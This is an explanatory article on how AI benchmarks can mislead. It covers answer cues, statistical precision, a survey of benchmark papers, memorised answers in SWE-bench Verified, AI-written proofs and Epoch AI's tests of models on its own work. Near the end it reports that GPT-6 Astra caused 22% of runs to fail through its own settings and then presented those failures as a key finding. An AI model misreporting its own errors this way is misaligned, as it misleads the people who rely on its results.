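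If a designer picks **misleading distractors** because they fooled a particular program, the test is unusually hard for that program and may be easy for another with different weaknesses, so it can't rank the two fairly. New distractors may also introduce new cues, as the extra options in MMLU-Pro apparently did.

**Free answers** remove the options, but a person or program then has to decide which answers are right. A program that looks for an exact match with "$31" will reject "thirty-one dollars". Answer matching solves most of this problem, but many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options.

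**Paired scoring** needs twins for every question, which are slow to write, and it makes scores less precise. With *n* independent items and a proportion *p* correct, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 90% on 273 Winograd sentences has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the same system gets 80% of 136 pairs right, the standard error is about 3.4 points. Two models scored on pairs would therefore have to differ by nearly twice as much as two models scored on single sentences before anyone could be confident that one was better.

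The most demanding remedy is to check that the items measure the same thing in people and machines. A full check needs a population of machines, and it isn't clear what that would be. A partial check is to compare which items each group finds hard. Suppose people and a model both score 50% on ten items, but people get the first five right and the model gets the last five right. Their equal scores don't reflect the same ability. This check requires human results for every item, not just an average. It also works better for finding a mismatch than for ruling one out, because a surface cue might happen to be strongest in the items people find easiest, and a model relying on that cue would find the same items easy.

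### What benchmark designers usually check

Bean and colleagues also measured how often the designers of language-model tests, or benchmarks, make checks like these. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for the three on machine learning and 2020 to 2024 for the three on language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 articles, and a language model reduced them further to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected and assessed the final 445.

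| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability or other quality being measured | 78.2% |
| Definition contested (of those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The last two figures are the most worrying. A designer without human results can't tell whether people find the questions clear. If there is no estimate of uncertainty, readers may mistake a chance difference between two models for a real one, as happened with the spread of scores on the reworded arithmetic problems.

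The 53.4% probably overstates good practice, because the reviewers counted articles whose authors merely suggested that their design was closer to what users want. The contested definitions are less of a fault than they sound, because a designer can't end the disagreement about what "reasoning" is but can say which meaning the test uses.

These counts are also approximate, despite their decimal places. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That level of agreement is respectable because nearly all the judgements involve some interpretation, but a difference of a few points in the table means little.

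### Memorised answers

A system can also score high because it has seen the questions and their answers before. Memorized answers help only on those questions or very similar ones, whereas a shortcut works on any new question that contains the cue.

| Source of the right answers | Old questions | New questions with the same cue | New questions without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | High | High | Low |
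| Memory | High | Low | Low |
| The ability | High | High | High |

Unpublished questions can therefore expose memory but not a shortcut like the Perl program's.

Memorization was a problem for SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report or request along with the project's code, writes a change, and succeeds if the changed code passes automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released this collection in August 2024 after engineers checked 1,699 problems from an older one. Developers of leading models then routinely reported their scores on it.

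In February 2026 OpenAI stopped doing so and advised others to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is bad marking. Engineers audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

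The second reason is that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. Each reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number.

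The two faults make each other worse. When the tests require a name that the problem doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix passes where a good programmer fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning mentioned that this setting was added in a later version of the software. Knowing a program's history is normally domain knowledge, but in this problem it amounted to knowing the answer in advance.

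The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the collection. If nobody could solve those without inside information, an honest score could be no higher than 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would have been hard to tell apart from better memory.

None of this shows that the models couldn't program. A model that can recite a fix might have been able to work it out anyway, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the 80.9% came from memory. A better test is also hard to find. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken.

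### Problems with no answer to give away

An unsolved problem has no known answer that could leak. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The question had been open since the 1970s, and AI systems produced the proofs.

It concerns two formulas that look almost the same. For a square of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row:

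- the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc*
- the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*

Larger squares have many more terms. With 20 rows and 20 columns, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion. There are clever ways to calculate the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found anything comparable for the permanent. The theorem explains why. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, according to Anthropic's proof, any method using only additions and multiplications needs at least about

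2^((log *n*)^(4/3))

steps for *n* rows, leaving out a constant in the exponent. A method that took *n*ᵏ steps, for some fixed *k*, would need 2^(*k* log *n*). Since (log *n*)^(4/3) is log *n* multiplied by (log *n*)^(1/3), and that multiplier eventually exceeds any fixed *k*, no such method can keep up.

A surface cue might have helped with the answer alone, since there were only two possibilities and most experts already believed this one. But a cue can't supply the proof. Anthropic's proof is in a form that the program Lean can check, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Guessing gets 25% on a four-option test, but it has practically no chance of producing a proof like this. Memory can't explain the proof either, because there was no earlier one.

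The proof also contains much domain knowledge. According to Fortnow, it splits the problem into two cases using a variant of one of Volker Strassen's ideas. It then handles one case with an argument about rank and the other with diagonalization, a technique Fortnow surveyed in 2000. The theorem provers of the 1960s had far less knowledge to guide them.

Published proofs are a poor guide to how often a system succeeds. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, less than 10% of the problems it had tried, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The successes are still impressive, because luck can't produce them, but nobody should expect such a system to solve the next open problem it gets.

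### Epoch AI's own work

People who can prove a famous theorem can usually do a lot of easier intellectual work too. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether leading models could do some of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

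Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round in October used 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. People marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The leading models scored 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to taking over the tasks, since they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

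GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own test had caused them.

The result of zero tasks slightly understates what the models can do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a group removes every task that models master, only tasks they fail will remain. The tasks also come from a single organization, which graded the results by its own preferences.

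Still, superficial constraints are unlikely to explain these failures. The models had tools and, for the graphic, many examples of Epoch's style, yet Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. This may partly explain why AI systems can prove theorems and still fail at office work. When Lean rejects a faulty proof, the system can try again, but no program could have detected that GPT-6 Astra's key finding was a mistake in the settings.
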